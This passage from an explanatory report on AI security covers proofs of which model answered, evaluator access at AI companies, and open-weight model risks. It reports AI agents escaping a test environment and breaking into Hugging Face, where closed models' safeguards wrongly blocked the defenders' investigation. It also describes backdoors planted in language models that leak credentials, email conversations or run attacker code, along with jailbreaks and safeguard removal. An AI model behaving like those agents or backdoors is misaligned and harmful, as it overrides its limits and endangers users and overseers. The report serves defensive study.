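This equals 12 when *x* is 0 and 10 when *x* is 1, and the two values add up to the score. The provider sends the formula on the right. The checker confirms that the total is 22, then picks a random number, say 7. At 7, the formula gives 12 − 7 − 49 = −44. The checker calculates that the input line gives 11, and the provider supplies the weight line's value, −4, with evidence that it matches the commitment. Since −4 × 11 = −44, the checker accepts.

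Suppose the provider had claimed a score of 23. It could have sent 12 − *x*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. But at 7 this formula gives −37, so the check would fail. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, and *Sable* picks from about 2¹²⁴ possible numbers, so a cheating provider has almost no chance of passing. In practice the provider derives the random number by hashing the proof so far, so the checker does not have to be online.

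This toy version is not zero-knowledge, because anyone who knows the inputs can divide the formula by 4 + *x* and read off both weights. A zero-knowledge system mixes in random numbers that hide the weights but leave the checks intact. For the non-linear steps in a real network, *Sable* uses fixed tables, and the proof shows that each input and its output appear together in a table.

### How fast are the proofs?

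In April 2026, Bicakci considered these proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. Two systems released in November have changed that, at least for fairly short texts. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* works on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system whose times come from *DiFR* (2025). The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares its name with Meta's model.

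| System | Model size | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass, after 986 seconds of preparation | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

When FlashProve handles many requests together, it speeds up to about 110 tokens per second, or roughly 9 seconds per request. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check one in about 20 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. The times are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware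 and proved slightly different things.

Generating a proof with FlashProve still takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. If a provider proved only one request in 1,000, chosen at random, its GPU time would rise by roughly 7 to 10%. If it had secretly given half its customers a cheaper model, ten random checks would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of exposing it. For this to work, the provider would have to send each answer before learning whether the checker would ask for a proof.

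A bigger obstacle is that the proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to switch its customers to the whole-number version. This may reduce quality only slightly, since Solberg found that two such models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

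Neither system could replace the TEE in the grant design yet. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for most grant proposals. *Sable* can handle 16,384, but Solberg warns that its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. In both systems the checker also has to know the prompt, which in the grant design contains the secret rubric.

### Which claims can each method support?

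| Question | Queries | Evaluators on site | Tests in a TEE | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model do well on test cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody also marks the answers |
| Did the approved model give this answer? | No | Only if the company's records are honest | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the proof software is correct |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | No | Yes, with wide enough access | No | No |
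| Are the weights safe from thieves? | No | Partly | No | No |

A triage model that underrates heart attacks in women would produce a valid proof with every wrong score. A proof, like a signature, can also be valid for a poisoned model. If an attacker hides instructions in a nurse's notes, the proof would still be valid, because the approved model did process those notes.

Proofs are more useful when combined with tests. An evaluator could measure a model's error rates for different groups of patients and publish them with the model's fingerprint. A hospital that buys answers from a remote service could then ask for proofs with the same fingerprint, to confirm that the answers come from the model the evaluator tested. The hospital that runs triage on its own server doesn't need these proofs, because it has the file and can check the supplier's signature.

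### Have Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in?

Only people inside a company can see whether it follows its own safety rules. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". By late November Anthropic had largely done this for one organisation, while OpenAI had offered much narrower access.

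Six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

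Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also pays for the work of its first named evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

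OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. On-site access is most useful for answering that question.

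OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That is a fair defence of running a pilot, but it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like. Its staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

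### What does one more person with access cost?

Each evaluator is another person whom a thief could bribe or trick. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. If 1,000 employees already know the secret, adding six evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.5%. If only 20 people know it, the chance rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, nearly a third higher. A company therefore has a much better reason to keep evaluators out of its smallest compartments than out of documents that most of its staff can read.

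Anthropic treats evaluators like employees under this arrangement, but says it withholds its model architecture from them because they may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It says it will generally try to share architectural details when a risk assessment really needs them. The METR team also works separately from its METR colleagues, and even those on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

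Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two further safeguards under discussion. Companies could have an employee watch the evaluators, or bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An observer would make theft harder but staff less willing to admit problems. The ban seems better, as long as it applies to individuals and not to whole organisations, because experienced evaluators are scarce.

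An evaluator's systems are a target too. In February, METR (2026) described its security measures, which include tests and audits at least once a year. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models the next month and used $600,000 worth of credits. A researcher had left a server exposed to the internet, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks. METR believes the thieves reached nothing sensitive, but the case supports Anthropic's decision to have evaluators work on Anthropic's computers.

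Evaluators can also make theft harder. METR says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also revealed new ones. Much of this work does not require a copy of the weights. Evaluators who interview staff or read incident logs need no access to the weights, and those who test a model can use the same restricted software that employees use under SL3.

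## What does security mean when the weights are public?

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so they have to make special arrangements for evaluators. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, so nobody needs permission to examine it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the confidentiality of those weights only. A company that builds on the model still has to protect its customers' data, its own instructions to the model and any weights it retrains. It also has to keep the model intact and running. Availability may improve, since the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's server.

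Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code secret, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Users can therefore see the weights but not how the developer produced them.

### Who provides the protection?

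In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies argue that a system's risk depends on what the model can do, how people use it and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its openness. Openness changes who has to provide those safeguards.

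Suppose a hospital pays for a closed model to summarise patients' notes. The provider usually filters dangerous requests, watches for misuse and can repair a fault for every customer at once. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead, it may receive only a set of files. It then needs its own filters and logs, and staff to watch them. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend controls that the operator can update quickly, such as limits on access and human oversight, because retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears.

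This division makes sense because the hospital knows how it uses the model and the developer doesn't. But a small clinic may have nobody who can do the work. It could pay another company to host the open model, but would then give up some of the control that made the model attractive.

Free tools such as Model Risk Bench may help. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes it as a set of tests and repair methods that Nvidia released on 1 December. Nvidia isn't a neutral adviser, since it sells the chips that companies buy to run open models and is expected to acquire Hugging Face, where developers share them.

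### Why check the origin before the behaviour?

Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a model's digital signature before testing what it does. Before an open model reaches a hospital, several people may have retrained it, compressed it or merged it with another model, then uploaded the result under a similar name. These changes can weaken the model's safeguards without reducing its accuracy, so a hospital that tests only for accuracy may not notice them.

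A published safety evaluation may also be of little use to the hospital if it downloads a different version from the one evaluated. According to the guidance, no amount of behavioral testing can establish what an artifact is, because testing only shows how it behaves.

Testing is also a poor way to find a rare fault. Suppose an attacker has altered a triage model so that it underrates patients with one particular combination of three codes. If each code has 50 possible values, there are 125,000 combinations. A hospital that tests 10,000 random cases has this chance of trying the dangerous one:

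1 − (1 − 1/125,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

Comparing the file's hash with the developer's signed one would reveal the change every time, whatever the combination was.

If a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise recording its integrity as an open risk. That is reasonable for a tool that drafts advertisements, but a hospital choosing a model for triage should probably pick a signed one.

### Backdoors that passed the tests

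A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers demonstrated several in 2026, often with small changes.

In November, Microsoft researchers planted a hidden backdoor in a model by altering fewer than ten neurons, the small units of a neural network, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one example of this technique, called Lazarus, a change of date could make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. Until the trigger appeared, the model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique. It requires access to the stored weights, so an intruder who gained that access could also use it on a company's private model.

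Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor attack on image classifiers that other people adapt for their own purposes. In one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before anyone adapted the altered model, the same rate as in an unaltered model, and nearly 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers tried six published defences. Two rated all six altered models as clean, and a third missed most of the models of one type. A fourth suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on. But the attacker has to guess roughly how the victim will use the model. After one bad guess, the adapted model was almost useless, which the victim would have noticed.

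A backdoor can also survive later training. *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted one in a language model by altering some of the data used to adapt it. The trigger was the length of the input, so filters had no suspicious words to find. The altered model could reveal its operator's private instructions. In another demonstration, once the conversation was long enough, it tried to email the conversation to someone in 75% of trials. After substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Three defences either failed or caught the backdoor by accident.

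The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Help Net Security reports that when the model ran inside a coding tool and its input contained the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

The researchers built these backdoors themselves, so their results don't show how many public models contain one. But a hospital should treat a clean scan as only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and should repeat its tests after adapting the model.

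### What can someone learn from the weights?

Access to the weights makes some useful checks possible. In February, Microsoft announced a scanner that searches a language model for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it relies on three signs. A backdoored model pays unusual attention to the trigger, tends to repeat the data used to poison it, and often reacts to an incomplete version of the trigger. The scanner extracts text the model has memorised and ranks the phrases that look most like triggers. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed service can't use it. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim that it finds every kind.

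Comparing a model's weights with the original's is a more reliable way to find a backdoor. Ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the model, while a backdoor like Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot such changes but needed the original weights to do so reliably. Open models have an advantage because their original weights are public. A hospital that buys an adapted version can make the comparison itself if it knows which model the supplier started from.

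The name on a model may not reveal where its weights came from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that, according to public documentation, some of Nvidia's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. An agency trying to avoid Chinese models could adopt a descendant of one by accident if it checked only the publisher's name. The study compares models' weights and behaviour to see whether such relationships remain detectable.

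Comparing a copy of the weights with the original shows only what has changed. If someone poisoned the first developer's training data to plant a backdoor, both files contain it. Nobody can reconstruct the training data from the weights, because training combines the effects of a huge number of examples in the same numbers. Many different groups of past patients could have produced a triage model with the weights 3 and 2. A large model may repeat some examples it has memorised, but those don't show what else it was trained on.

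An operator might be able to rule out a backdoor in a very small model by trying every input. A triage model that takes a dozen fields, each with ten possible values, has a trillion possible inputs. At a million per second, a computer could test them all in under 12 days, and a program could check that a worse oxygen reading never lowers a patient's urgency. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

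### The dispute over publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter that asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had 25 signatories at first, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. More than 70 companies had taken part by the time CBS News published *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies accept that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argue that openness lets more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

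The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of Nvidia and more than 35 partners, cites a break-in at Hugging Face as its founding case, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

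The case shows that a company under attack can't always wait for a supplier to lift a restriction. Running a model locally also lets investigators keep stolen passwords and other evidence on site. But the obstacle was the safeguards, not the secrecy of the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private could still give approved defenders a less restricted version, as long as it approved them before an emergency.

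Critics reply that attackers get the same freedom. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. People can also remove a model's safeguards after release. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals somebody has removed. Some may be near-duplicates, but removal is clearly common.

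The security company Mindgard also tricked Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 into giving instructions for chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence against open weights, because people trick closed models too. But Anthropic could ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, while Moonshot cannot stop people from using copies of Kimi on their own computers.

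The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" but warns that they can spread harmful capabilities "rapidly and irreversibly". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also stresses that nobody can recall a released model.

Both sides compare models with ordinary software, where publishing the code helps people repair it. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that visible flaws can be fixed. This argument holds for flaws that harm the person running the model, who will want the repaired version, but not for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei therefore has good reason to doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, although his company sells access to closed models. His colleague Guillaume Princen goes too far in saying that open models carry "more risk by definition",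 since a published model that can only rate patients' urgency would not help anyone make a weapon.

The case for publishing therefore depends mostly on what the model can do, which somebody has to test before release. Few developers test enough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models. Only one fulfilled all four of the evaluation practices checked for, and most fulfilled none. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). This seems backwards, because a check before release is most valuable when nobody can undo the release.

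There are options between publishing everything and banning publication. A US government report, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended monitoring the leading closed models for early warning, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories release capable open models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get legal protection to cooperate on security. Delaying release would give defenders time to prepare, but a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model that isn't ready.

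### A triage tool built on an open model

Suppose a hospital retrains an open-weight language model on its own records to read nurses' notes and suggest an urgency score. The tool is critical, but the weights it started from are public.

| Part of the tool | Can the hospital keep it confidential? | What the hospital should verify |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | No | The file matches the developer's signed version |
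| Retrained weights | Yes, and it should, because they may reveal patients' records | The changes from the original look like ordinary retraining |
| Instructions to the model | Partly, because the model may repeat them | They contain no passwords |
| Patients' notes and logs | Yes | The server has no route to the internet |
| Scores | Only staff who treat the patient need them | They are in range, and a nurse can overrule them |

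RAND's catalogue recommends isolating stored weights from outside access. For this tool, that advice applies to the retrained version. The hospital also has to protect the original weights from tampering, but it would waste money by hiding them, since they are already public.

An attacker could practise on the original model in private, as with a stolen copy of the grid model, to find wording that lowers a patient's score. The hospital should therefore limit the harm a successful attack could do. The model should have no tools for sending email or running programs, and a simple rule outside the model could mark every patient with a dangerously low oxygen reading as urgent, whatever the model's score.

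The hospital should run its safety tests on the retrained model, because a backdoor like BadBone would not have shown up before retraining. The tests should include very long notes as well as typical ones. The hospital should also repeat the comparison with the original after every update, and keep the signed original on its own disk in case the developer's page disappears.
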